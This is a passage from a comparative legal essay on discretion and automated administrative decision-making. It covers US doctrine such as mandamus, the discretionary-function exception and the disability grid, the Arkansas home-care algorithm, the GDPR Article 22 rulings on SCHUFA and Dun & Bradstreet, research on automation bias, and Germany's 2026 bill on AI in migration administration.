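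People exercise discretion when they decide that marks in history count twice as much as marks in mathematics, but they make that choice once for everyone. The algorithm's arithmetic then involves no discretion, and it may settle the result for most applicants.

The statute exempted these local algorithms from the ordinary transparency rules to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Applicants could ask only for the criteria and the academic reasons for their own result. The Senate tried to abolish the exemption in the 2018 bill. Joissains argued that a university could easily publish how its ranking software worked and add that the committee might have changed the ranking afterwards.

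A students' union, UNEF, later challenged the exemption, and in April 2020 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld it with a reservation. After each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used and state how far it used algorithms to apply them. The court also held that an institution may not decide on an applicant by algorithm alone, because the committee and the head of the institution have to assess the applicant's merits. Publication comes too late to help anyone rejected that year, but it helps the next year's applicants and lets outsiders compare universities.

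A hypothetical history department has 300 places and 2,400 applicants. One applicant's marks fell sharply in the spring when she was nursing her father, and she explains this in her statement. The software ranks her 900th. If the committee reads only the files ranked from 250 to 400 and gives every statement the same default mark, nobody learns about her father. *Crédit foncier* requires an individual examination for circumstances like hers. A language model could read all 2,400 statements in an afternoon. Under the 2020 ruling, it could not decide her application by itself, but it could refer her file to the committee.

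## The United States: ministerial duties, and judgement turned into rules

American law also separates acts that leave an official no choice from acts that involve discretion, but judges developed the distinction mainly to define their own role. They use it to decide when a court may order an official to act, when it must leave a decision alone, and when the government has to pay for a mistake. No general federal statute limits automation the way § 35a does in Germany. American agencies have often turned a judgement into a fixed rule, which a clerk or a program can then apply. Some of these rules work well, but one in Arkansas cut disabled residents' home care by almost half, according to the people who sued.

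### What a court may order

In 1801 President Adams appointed William Marbury justice of the peace for the District of Columbia and signed his commission, but the next Secretary of State, James Madison, withheld the document. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) the Supreme Court explained that courts cannot interfere where the law lets the executive choose, for example whom to nominate. But the law required the secretary to deliver a signed and sealed commission, and Marbury had a right to his. He still didn't get it, because the Court held that Congress could not constitutionally let him bring such a case directly to the Supreme Court.

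The order Marbury wanted is called mandamus. Courts normally used it only to enforce "a specific, unequivocal command", or ministerial duty, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). People now usually rely instead on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets a court compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld. The Court held in *Norton* that the old limit also applies to the APA.

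In that case, environmental groups wanted the Bureau of Land Management to protect land in Utah from off-road vehicles. Under the statute, the government "shall" manage the areas so as not to impair their suitability as wilderness until Congress decided whether to designate them. The court ruled unanimously against the groups, because a court can compel only a discrete act that the law requires, and the statute fixed the goal but let the bureau choose the means. A German lawyer who looked for the word "must" would have wrongly classed the bureau's decision as rule-bound.

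Sometimes the law requires an agency to act but lets it decide how. Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. The Court explained that if the commission had missed the deadline, a judge could have ordered it to issue rules but could not have dictated their content.

### Choices that courts leave alone

The APA bars courts from reviewing agency action that is "committed to agency discretion by law". The Supreme Court applies this mainly where a statute gives judges no standard for judging the decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against lethal injection drugs that it had not approved for that use. The agency declined, and the Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

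This matters for the kind of automation that Covilla and the French Senate's committee thought relatively harmless, in which a program chooses whom to inspect or investigate. If an American agency let a program decide which complaints to pursue, people whose complaints it dropped would usually be unable to challenge the choice in court.

Courts can still review most discretionary decisions, and they set aside those that are arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, including decisions made with algorithms. De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* describes a New York case in which an algorithm reassessed property values, but the owners whose property had lost value did not get lower taxes. The state court based its judgment on the principle that the administration must not act arbitrarily.

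### When the government pays for a mistake

People can sue the United States for the negligence of its employees, but not over the exercise of a "discretionary function". The Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) set out how to apply this exception. In May 1979 two-month-old Kevan Berkovitz swallowed a dose of polio vaccine. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family argued that one federal agency should not have licensed the vaccine and that another should not have released the batch.

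Under the Court's test, a judge first asks whether the employee had a choice. If a statute, regulation or agency policy prescribes what to do, the employee had none, and the exception does not apply. If there was a choice, the judge asks whether it was based on social, economic or political policy, which is the kind of choice Congress wanted to shield.

The agency could not lawfully license a vaccine before receiving the manufacturer's test data, so a claim that it had done this could proceed. It was harder to classify a claim that the agency had looked at the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine was safe enough. One of the safety standards required a comparison of how the vaccine and a reference product affected the nervous systems of monkeys. The family saw the comparison as applied science, while the government said it involved considerable policy judgement. The Court left the question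 to the trial court.

Suppose the family was right that the comparison takes scientific judgement but involves no policy. The same act then counts as discretionary under one American test and not under the other two:

| Purpose of the test | What makes an act discretionary | Judging whether the vaccine met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering an official to act (mandamus) | the law leaves something to judgement | discretionary, so a court could not dictate the answer |
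| Excluding court review under the APA | the law gives a court no standard to apply | not discretionary, so a court could review it |
| Shielding the government from damages | the judgement is one of public policy | not discretionary, so the government could be liable |

Driving is a simpler example because it takes constant judgement, so no court would order an official when to brake. Yet if she hits a cyclist on her way to a home visit, the exception does not protect the government. The Supreme Court said so in a footnote that a federal appeals court quoted in *O'Toole v. United States* (2002), in a passage reproduced by the legal research service Alexi.

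That footnote comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), which otherwise broadened the exception. The case concerned federal regulators involved in running a failing savings bank. The Court held that even day-to-day management decisions can be protected. The test is whether the decision is "susceptible to policy analysis", whatever the official had in mind when making it.

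Sisk (2025), in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, objects that the lower courts now protect the government whenever its lawyers can later think of a policy reason for a decision, even one that played no part in it. This criticism would apply especially well to automated decisions, because the government could try to defend a program's harmful choice in a damages suit with a policy reason invented for the trial, even if no official had considered the choice. In an ordinary challenge to a decision, however, American courts hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, much as German courts refuse to accept considerations that nobody weighed.

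The boundary of the exception is still in dispute. In 2025 the Supreme Court allowed a suit by an Atlanta family whose home FBI agents had raided by mistake (Congressional Research Service, *Martin v. United States*). The justices did not decide whether the agents' protected discretion covered the mistake, and sent that question back to the appeals court. An American law that reserved "discretionary" decisions for humans would have to define the word, because judges could not simply adopt its existing meaning.

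### Who reads a vague statute

For forty years, American agencies also had some freedom to choose what an ambiguous statute meant. Under the 1984 ruling in *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from the agency's view, particularly if the agency has held it consistently since Congress passed the statute, but it does not bind them.

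Covilla understands the ruling to mean that judges may still defer once they have found a statute ambiguous, but that describes *Chevron* more than what replaced it. Replacing *Chevron* brings American law closer to the German treatment of vague legal terms. If a benefits agency's program treats back pay as "regular income", a court owes that interpretation no deference, whether a lawyer or a programmer chose it.

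But the Court still allows Congress to give agencies discretion, either by expressly letting an agency define a term or by using a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Where the best reading of a statute is that it gives the agency discretion, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned properly. German courts recognise a margin of appreciation much less readily. An American judge interpreting a word like "reliable" would first have to work out whether Congress wanted the courts or the agency to decide what it covers.

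It is less clear how closely courts will review the application of a vague term to one person's facts. In 1944 the Supreme Court deferred to the National Labor Relations Board's conclusion that newsboys were "employees". The *Loper Bright* majority said such deference was limited to questions closely tied to the facts, and that the Court had applied it inconsistently even then.

American courts still review an agency's findings of fact deferentially. In formal proceedings, they overturn a finding only if substantial evidence does not support it. German administrative courts, by contrast, establish the facts again for themselves. Suppose a language model read a claimant's medical file and concluded that she could lift 20 pounds, and the agency adopted this as its finding. An American court would decide independently what the statute means by "disability", but it would examine the lifting finding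 much less closely, even though such a finding can decide a disability case.

### The disability grid

American disability benefits go only to people whose condition keeps them from doing their previous job or any other substantial work that exists in the national economy. Deciding whether a claimant could do other work once required a separate judgement in each case. An official established what the claimant could still do, and then a vocational expert usually testified about whether jobs existed for such a person. Critics often faulted the experts for treating similar claimants differently.

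In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a table, which lawyers call the grid. For each combination of physical capacity, age, education and work experience that it covers, the grid gives an answer of disabled or not disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) concerned a hotel maid, Carmen Campbell, who had applied in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. The hearing officer, called an administrative law judge, agreed that she could no longer work as a maid but found that she could do "light work", which means lifting up to 20 pounds at times and up to 10 pounds frequently.

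| | As the judge found | If she could do only sedentary work |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 52 ("closely approaching advanced age") | same |
| Education | limited, but able to read English | same |
| Previous work | unskilled | same |
| Physical capacity | light work | sedentary work |
| Answer from the grid | not disabled | disabled |

An appeals court objected that nobody had named a job Campbell could do, but the Supreme Court upheld the grid. The agency must decide what each claimant can do from evidence at a hearing, because the answer depends on the person. Whether the economy has enough jobs for people with certain abilities is a general question, which the agency may answer once for everybody in a regulation. The Court added that revisiting this general question at each hearing would burden an agency that received about 2.3 million disability claims in the 1981 fiscal year.

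This way of removing judgement is more careful than a ban on automating discretion, because it depends on what the judgement is about. Finland's law divides cases in a similar way. The grid is a published regulation with legal force, unlike the guidelines by which a German authority binds itself.

Under the regulation, officials must not apply the grid where it describes a claimant inaccurately. They also must not apply the age limits mechanically in borderline cases, which helps someone a few weeks short of the next age group. A program could easily flag such birthdays, but it would have much more trouble detecting that the grid omits something important about a claimant. In Campbell's case, the human judge did not notice such an omission either.

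One doctor had written that Campbell could return to "light-duty work", without explaining the phrase. Another had reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, but the judge rejected that report as having no basis. When he asked Campbell at the hearing whether she could bend, she replied that her doctor had warned her not to lift weights. He did not ask how much she could lift. Campbell had no lawyer, and the judge never told her what "light work" meant or that her claim depended on it.

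She later applied again, and the agency found her disabled from January 1981. As Justice Brennan noted, the new decision relied on severe emotional complications that the first judge had not explored. A program given the first judge's findings would have applied the table correctly and refused her too. The mistake was in the findings, which a human had made after a hearing in person. Assigning an official to the steps that need judgement is therefore a safeguard only if the official investigates.

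Fixing a general fact in a regulation also disadvantages claimants. Campbell could argue at her hearing that she was too weak for light work, but she could not dispute whether suitable jobs existed. If the table isn't updated when the economy changes, each claimant gets an outdated answer to that question.

An agency that gives up discretion can also lose legal protection. In *Berkovitz*, the law let the agency choose how to control batches of vaccine, but the family alleged that it had adopted a binding policy of testing every batch and stopping unsafe ones. The Court held that, if so, the agency was not protected when it released a batch that staff knew to be unsafe. The same reasoning should apply to a computer program that departs from its agency's binding rule, although people seeking damages face other obstacles.

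### Solar permits in California

California shows that automation can work well when lawmakers first remove the need for judgement. State law requires cities and counties to approve solar energy systems through a building permit or similar nondiscretionary permit. Officials may check only whether the system meets health and safety requirements, so they can't refuse panels because neighbours dislike how they look. If officials find, on substantial evidence, that an installation could cause specific harm to health or safety, they may require a further permit, for which they can examine the project individually.

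In 2022 the legislature went further with Senate Bill 379. The law requires local governments to use an online platform that checks applications automatically and either issues permits in real time or lets the local government do so. The law covers home systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts, far more than most houses need, and batteries connected to them. Places with more than 50,000 residents had to comply by the end of September 2023, and smaller cities a year later. Counties with fewer than 150,000 residents are exempt, as are the cities in them.

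The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, a federal research institute, developed SolarAPP+, a widely used platform for solar permits. A contractor enters details of the equipment, wiring and roof. The software checks them against the building, electrical and fire codes, and if everything complies, the contractor can have the permit the same day.

The software checks only the contractor's description of the roof. If she enters the wrong breaker size, it may approve plans for a dangerous installation. But an inspector visits after the panels are up and can demand changes. This inspection contributes at least as much to the automation's safety as the absence of discretion does. Few benefit decisions have a similar check, because nobody visits people who were refused benefits to see whether the refusal was right.

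California first made the permit nondiscretionary and then authorised its automation, which are the two steps that § 35a implies. The result gives the German limit some support, but California's automation also depends heavily on the precise technical codes. A rule that merely required every installation to be "reasonably safe" would be much harder to automate.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people to wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to judge how many hours of care each person needed. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the department started to use a computer method called Resource Utilization Groups instead in January 2016. The new programme, ARChoices, served about 8,800 people.

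Seven of them sued in January 2017. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged that the switch had cut their care by an average of 43 per cent and left them with too little. A cut of that size would reduce eight hours of help a day to about four and a half. In November 2017 the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that protected the plaintiffs.

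The software also contained mistakes. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the version in use failed to account for problems caused by diabetes, and that an error in how it handled cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly to their disadvantage. Nobody had chosen either mistake as a policy, but for the people affected, the faulty code was in practice the rule that set their hours.

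The courts stopped the algorithm because the state had not properly adopted a rule to govern it, not because it had replaced human discretion. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using it until the state did so. A week later he again ordered the department to stop and told its lawyers to explain why it was not in contempt of court, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. The state could in principle have adopted the same formula again with proper notice. Public comments might have exposed the omission of diabetes problems, but the procedure guaranteed only a chance to raise it.

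The department could not go back to relying on the nurses' discretion either. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, the federal Medicaid agency told Arkansas that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". While German law keeps discretion for humans, the federal agency refused to let humans use it here and insisted on the approved method.

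Arkansas had a reason to use a formula, since two nurses may give the same person different hours of care, just as vocational experts used to disagree about jobs. But Arkansas standardised each person's need, whereas the disability grid standardised only a fact about the economy and left each claimant's abilities to a hearing. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Heckler v. Campbell* gives little support to Arkansas's approach, because how much help someone needs to get out of bed differs from person to person. The state could have used the formula to suggest a normal range and let a nurse depart from it with written reasons.

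### Rules that programmers write

Ten years before Judge Griffen's ruling, the law professor Danielle Citron described the underlying problem in *Technological Due Process*. She argued that programmers routinely change policy when they translate it from ordinary language into code. In effect, they make rules without the public notice and comment that American law generally requires for new regulations. Neither the people affected nor the courts can easily see how far the code departs from the official rule.

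Citron's leading example was Colorado, where programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system by 2007. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in the law. The law gave the programmers no choice about this, so their error was to misstate a fixed rule, not to fail to exercise discretion.

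Citron also explains why individual hearings rarely correct such errors. Hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. And when American courts decide how much procedure the constitution requires, they weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Having an expert examine a program might cost 50,000 dollars, which seems absurd in a dispute over 200 dollars a month. The benefit is much larger if the same error affects 8,800 people, but a judge who hears one claim at a time may never count the benefit to all of them.

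Citron used American lawyers' distinction between rules and standards to decide what agencies should automate. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because someone has to judge what is reasonable given the weather and the road. A rule-based program can apply a standard only after someone has replaced it with a rule, so Citron wanted people to keep making the decisions for which a standard is better.

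This limit fits the difficult cases better than the German limit does. Humans would decide both whether the roofer is reliable and how many hours of care people in Arkansas receive, even if the law doesn't call those decisions discretionary. But part of the reasoning assumes a program that follows fixed rules, and how well language models apply standards has to be tested by experiment. Language models also make hidden rulemaking harder to prevent, because an agency can invite public comments on its instructions to a model but not on exactly how the model will apply them.

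The law is unsettled on when an agency must put software through rulemaking. Federal law exempts rules about an agency's own organisation and procedure, so a tool that only sorts incoming mail should not need public comment. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* proposes judging a system by what it does. If officials have to use it and it makes some lawful results harder for them to reach, it may bind them much like a regulation. The test is sensible, but an agency could easily argue that its system only helps staff write more clearly.

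*The Automated Administrative State*, a later article by Citron and Ryan Calo, accepts that agencies need modern tools but argues that they should adopt only those that strengthen the reasons for trusting an agency with power. Arkansas fails that test because it replaced the nurses' expertise with a formula that its own staff had trouble checking.

### The AI rules of 2025 and 2026

Under President Biden, federal AI policy came closest to using discretion as a test. Covilla notes that the 2023 executive order on AI did not prohibit using AI in discretionary decisions. For public benefits, however, the order called for processes "to retain appropriate levels of discretion of expert agency staff". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

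In April 2025 the White House budget office issued new instructions to federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21. The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put a set of minimum practices in place for such systems. Among other things, they must:

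- test the system before using it and assess its likely impact
- monitor how it performs and train the staff who operate it
- make sure that humans can oversee it and intervene
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate

Otherwise, agencies must stop using the system unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The test does not depend on whether the decision is discretionary, and a system stays in the category even if an official signs the decision, as long as the system's output remains a principal basis for it.

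State laws from 2025 also focus on how a decision affects the person. In Texas, Senate Bill 1964 gives state and local authorities extra duties when an AI system is meant to make or control decisions about access to a government service. Montana's House Bill 178 requires a human in a responsible position to review AI decisions that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seeks to override many state AI laws, but it directs officials not to propose overriding a state's rules on its own use of AI.

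A test based on effects would cover the roofer's trade ban, which the German ban on automating discretion does not cover. It would also cover a model that read Carmen Campbell's medical reports and proposed "light work", even if a judge signed the decision. But the federal memorandum also has a gap, because its definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people. A program that looked up Campbell's answer in the grid would therefore be exempt from the minimum practices. That exemption is easy to defend, but a federal agency that used fixed formulas to set care hours, as Arkansas did, could claim it too.

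## When an official signs what the machine proposed

If an official signs a decision, § 35a VwVfG does not prohibit it, and the conditions that Article 47 of the French Act sets for fully automated decisions do not apply, because both provisions cover only decisions a machine makes alone. Suppose a trade office has a language model read the indebted roofer's file. The model recommends closing his firm because he is unreliable, and banning him from all other trades. An official signs both bans after two minutes, as she does with almost every recommendation. Formally a human has decided, but the roofer would have got the same result without her.

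### A credit score as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Public authorities depend mostly on the exception for national law. Even under an exception, an automated decision may use sensitive data only with suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

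In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that organizations cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and has to look at the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When she asked how the agency had calculated it, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only provided information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took no action against SCHUFA, so she sued. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be the automated decision.

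The Court held that a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. It read the word "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was automated, and it affected the woman significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court also reasoned that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have to ask the bank for an explanation, which the bank usually couldn't give, while SCHUFA could give one but wouldn't have to.

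No bank was obliged to follow SCHUFA's score, so a recommendation can fall under Article 22 even if the person who receives it is free to ignore it. People draw strongly on a recommendation if they follow it in "almost all cases", but the Court set no minimum rate, so following it 70 per cent of the time might not be enough.

### What the person may ask

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court explained what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated assessment that her credit was too poor. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be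 enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

The trade office could follow this suggestion even with a language model. It could change the roofer's tax debt from 38,000 euros to 20,000, rerun the file and tell him whether the model still recommends a ban. That would help him more than a page of generated reasons, but it would not reveal the principles by which the model weighs debts against old convictions. It is uncertain whether this test alone would satisfy the Court.

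In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which the law permits solely automated decisions. A company could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The exception for national law, on which authorities depend, would stay much the same. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to the change. PRO ASYL's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a refugee organisation's comments on a German bill, still relied on the existing right in July 2026.

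### When an authority follows its own system

SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, whereas the trade office both runs the model and issues the ban. The roofer can take all his questions to one authority, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. The Court's answer also concerned contracts, and a national court would have to extend it to official decisions. The rest of the reasoning fits, because the model evaluates the roofer automatically and, if officials follow it in almost all cases, its recommendation settles whether he keeps his firm. A court could also treat the two-minute signature as a token gesture and reach the same result without relying on SCHUFA.

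If Article 22 applies, the office needs a law that authorises automated trade bans and protects the people concerned, and no known German provision does this. The Court interpreted only the GDPR, so how to classify the ban under § 35a is a separate question. A German judge could regard the same ban as an automated decision under EU law and as a human one under § 35a.

Article 22 does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions, so it would protect the roofer equally against the closure of his firm and the ban from other trades. But it protects only individuals, so the brass band, which is an association, could not invoke it against the instrument fund.

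German law has an additional remedy for discretionary decisions, because failing to use discretion is itself a legal error. An official who believes she must follow the model makes the same mistake as the building authority that thought it had to stop the work. It is reasonable to say the same of an official who never considers departing from the model's recommendation. If either official banned the roofer from other trades, the ban would be unlawful. The roofer cannot use this argument against the closure of his firm, because that decision is bound.

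The failure is hard to prove because a language model can draft reasons that mention the instalment plan, weigh it against the debt and conclude that the ban is proportionate, and these will read as though somebody used discretion. A log showing how briefly the official had the file open would be good evidence, but the office has to keep the log and the roofer first has to suspect something. An official who studies the file and then agrees with the model has used her discretion, and German law doesn't limit how often she may agree.

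The Défenseur des droits, the independent French authority that defends people's rights against public services, receives few complaints about algorithms, according to its report *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024). People complain about the result instead, because they cannot see how the public service reached it. Some complaints still point to possible systemic problems, especially with Affelnet, the software that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools.

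The Défenseur des droits also questions how much humans contribute to decisions that authorities call "partly automated". French authorities have a good reason to prefer that label, because the ban on using sensitive data and the rule that a missing notice makes a decision void apply only to fully automated decisions. A quick click by an official can therefore exempt the authority from both rules.

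### How often people correct the machine

A human signature protects the roofer only if officials notice when a recommendation is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, written before authorities began to use language models widely, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that called for human oversight, and found that they rarely cited evidence that people could provide it. Most of the research Green reviewed suggested that people couldn't do so reliably. Requiring a human could make matters worse by making faulty systems look safe and shifting the blame to the officials who used them. Green wanted agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it.

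Until 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, they did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases. This doesn't show that they missed errors, since careful officials would also rarely change the results of a program that was almost always right.

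In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a child-protection system to show wrong risk scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. These workers could compare the score with other information about the family, including what the caller had told them. The official who reads only the model's summary of the roofer's file has no other information to compare it with.

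Researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice and count how many people catch them. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with mistakes planted in three of the six cases. The doctors with the faulty advice scored 73 per cent on average and the others 85 per cent. The study had no group without advice, so part of the difference may reflect how much the correct advice helped. But the training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors.

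How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who had to correct each suggestion they marked as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to mark them. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. The trade official can accept a recommendation with one click, but she probably has to write the reasons herself if she rejects it.

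People may also fail to notice a bias that runs through many recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 1,400 professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. They followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. They saw applicants one at a time, which makes a bias hard to recognise.

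This deference may have little to do with machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group made up of civil servants. Participants making hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. So an official who signs whatever a junior colleague drafts may be no better a safeguard than one who signs whatever a model proposes. However, different junior colleagues make different mistakes, whereas one model can repeat the same mistake in every file.

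None of the experiments tested officials who decide about trade bans, and the error rates would surely differ there. The trade office could measure its own error rate by mixing wrong recommendations into the real ones, counting how many its officials catch, and withdrawing them before anyone sends a notice. If officials catch two in 50, the model in effect decides alone, even though an official signs.

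### The asylum and visa bill

A bill before the German parliament relies heavily on the distinction between supporting a decision and making it. The federal cabinet adopted it on 29 July 2026, and the Bundestag first debated it on 8 October. Experts' views at a committee hearing on 23 November ranged from clear approval to complete rejection, according to *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026). *Automatisiert ins Risiko* (Köver and Biselli, 2026) reported that the bill was still before parliament three days later.

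The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), covers asylum, visas and residence permits. The government argues that the authorities lack the staff to process a growing number of applications in reasonable time, and that their practice is inconsistent. In *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026) accept that staff are short but point out that first-time asylum applications fell from 330,000 in 2023 to about 130,000 in 2025.

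| | What the system does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Support with applications | learns from personal data in the authorities' files when an application meets the conditions, and how to check the evidence | examines the case and decides |
| Monitoring of past procedures | looks for patterns in closed cases, for example whether applicants with certain characteristics are often refused | can use the patterns to judge how closely to examine new applications |
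| Internet comparison | compares a doubtful statement with public information, including social media | needs concrete grounds for doubt beforehand and must assess the result personally |

In its reasons for the bill, the government promises that automated systems will not replace the examination of individual cases or shape decisions "bindingly". SCHUFA's score wasn't binding either. The bill itself requires a human assessment only for the internet comparison. For monitoring, the government claims that two paragraphs of the new asylum provision keep humans responsible for decisions, but one deals with discriminatory algorithms and the other with intimate private information.

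Suppose a man applies for asylum, says he grew up in a certain town and submits a school certificate from there. The monitoring has found that many certificates from that town were false, which the government lists as a possible ground for doubt. The authority may then run an internet comparison, and the program finds a man of the same name who went to school 300 kilometres away. The official now has two results that seem to confirm each other, although the authority ran the search only because of the first. She has to check whether the other man is a namesake, but she may not do so very carefully if she has 20 more files to finish that day.

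The ministry's June draft was stricter on this point. As PRO ASYL quotes it, the draft barred using monitoring results to assess or predict individuals' behaviour, reliability or other characteristics. The cabinet's version bars only "profiling" as the GDPR defines it, meaning automated evaluation of a person. An official who reads about a pattern and becomes more suspicious of the applicant is probably not profiling him in that sense.

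Monitoring could also help applicants. If it showed that one office refuses twice as many similar applications as another, the authority could find out why. The government hopes to make decisions more consistent. But Köver and Biselli think the monitoring looks like a way to sort applications into simple ones and ones that need a closer look. An official who expects a simple case may miss what is unusual about it.

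Refugee status is a bound decision because the authority must recognise an applicant who meets the conditions. Whether he meets them often depends on whether the official believes him. PRO ASYL argues that judging this requires a personal impression of the applicant, and that contradictions in his account often come from traumatic experiences. It fears that a person will still formally decide but no longer engage with the case. German law's rule against neglecting discretion would not help him, since the decision is bound, although it might help an applicant for a discretionary residence permit. An asylum seeker who is refused can go to court, where judges examine his account again, but he needs to know what to contest.

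Welfens and colleagues report the criticism that the bill doesn't explain how authorities should prevent automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They also warn that language models can carry biases from past decisions into new ones. Experts at the November hearing feared that the systems would repeat the authorities' old mistakes, according to MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026). The bill requires authorities to prevent discriminatory algorithms and train the staff who carry out monitoring and internet comparisons, and the government plans an evaluation at least every five years. But training didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan, and many applicants will have received their decisions before the first evaluation. A more direct safeguard would be to require officials to record their own view of an applicant's account before they see the system's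 result, though this would save less time.

If officials nearly always followed the system, its output could itself count as the decision under Article 22. The bill would then offer the authorities little protection, because the government wrote it assuming that humans decide, and it does not authorise automated decisions. Asylum files also contain sensitive data, such as religion and political opinions, for which Article 22 sets stricter conditions.

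An applicant could then also demand the explanation described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Since 2017, the German asylum office has used software that estimates applicants' origins from their dialect. According to PRO ASYL, the office refused requests for the test's data protection assessment and the images shown to applicants during the test, because applicants might adapt their answers and deceive the system. That worry is a reasonable ground for not publishing the test, but a weaker one for withholding an explanation from a man whom the software has placed in the wrong region. Under the Court's ruling, a judge or data protection authority could at least examine what the office wants to keep secret.

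## How a rule program and a language model each apply a vague term

A vague word in a statute eventually has to become a yes or a no, whether a machine decides alone or an official signs its proposal. Programmers usually keep such words out of a rule program. When Sergot, Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program in 1986, they bypassed phrases such as "without undue delay". A Spanish program called s(LAW) keeps the vague word, works out what would follow from each reading and leaves the choice to a human. A language model also keeps the word, but produces one reading and a decision based on it.

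### School places in Madrid

Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) tried s(LAW) on the rules for allocating places at publicly funded secondary schools in the Madrid region. If a school has more applicants than places, it awards points for things like a sibling at the school, a home nearby or a low family income. The law fixes nearly all of these points, but each school may give a few for circumstances it chooses.

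The program uses a simplified version of the rules. A pupil may get a place if she meets one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school or living nearby, and no exception applies. The exception covers pupils from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section but lack the required English certificate. The program doesn't add up points or rank pupils.

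"Nearby" means in the same education district. In a case of force majeure, for instance if a storm makes a school unusable, a pupil from another district can also meet this requirement. No rule lists in advance what counts as force majeure. Put into plain words, the code for this part is:

```
near the school     if  same education district
near the school     if  not same education district
                        and force majeure
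force majeure       if  not "no force majeure"
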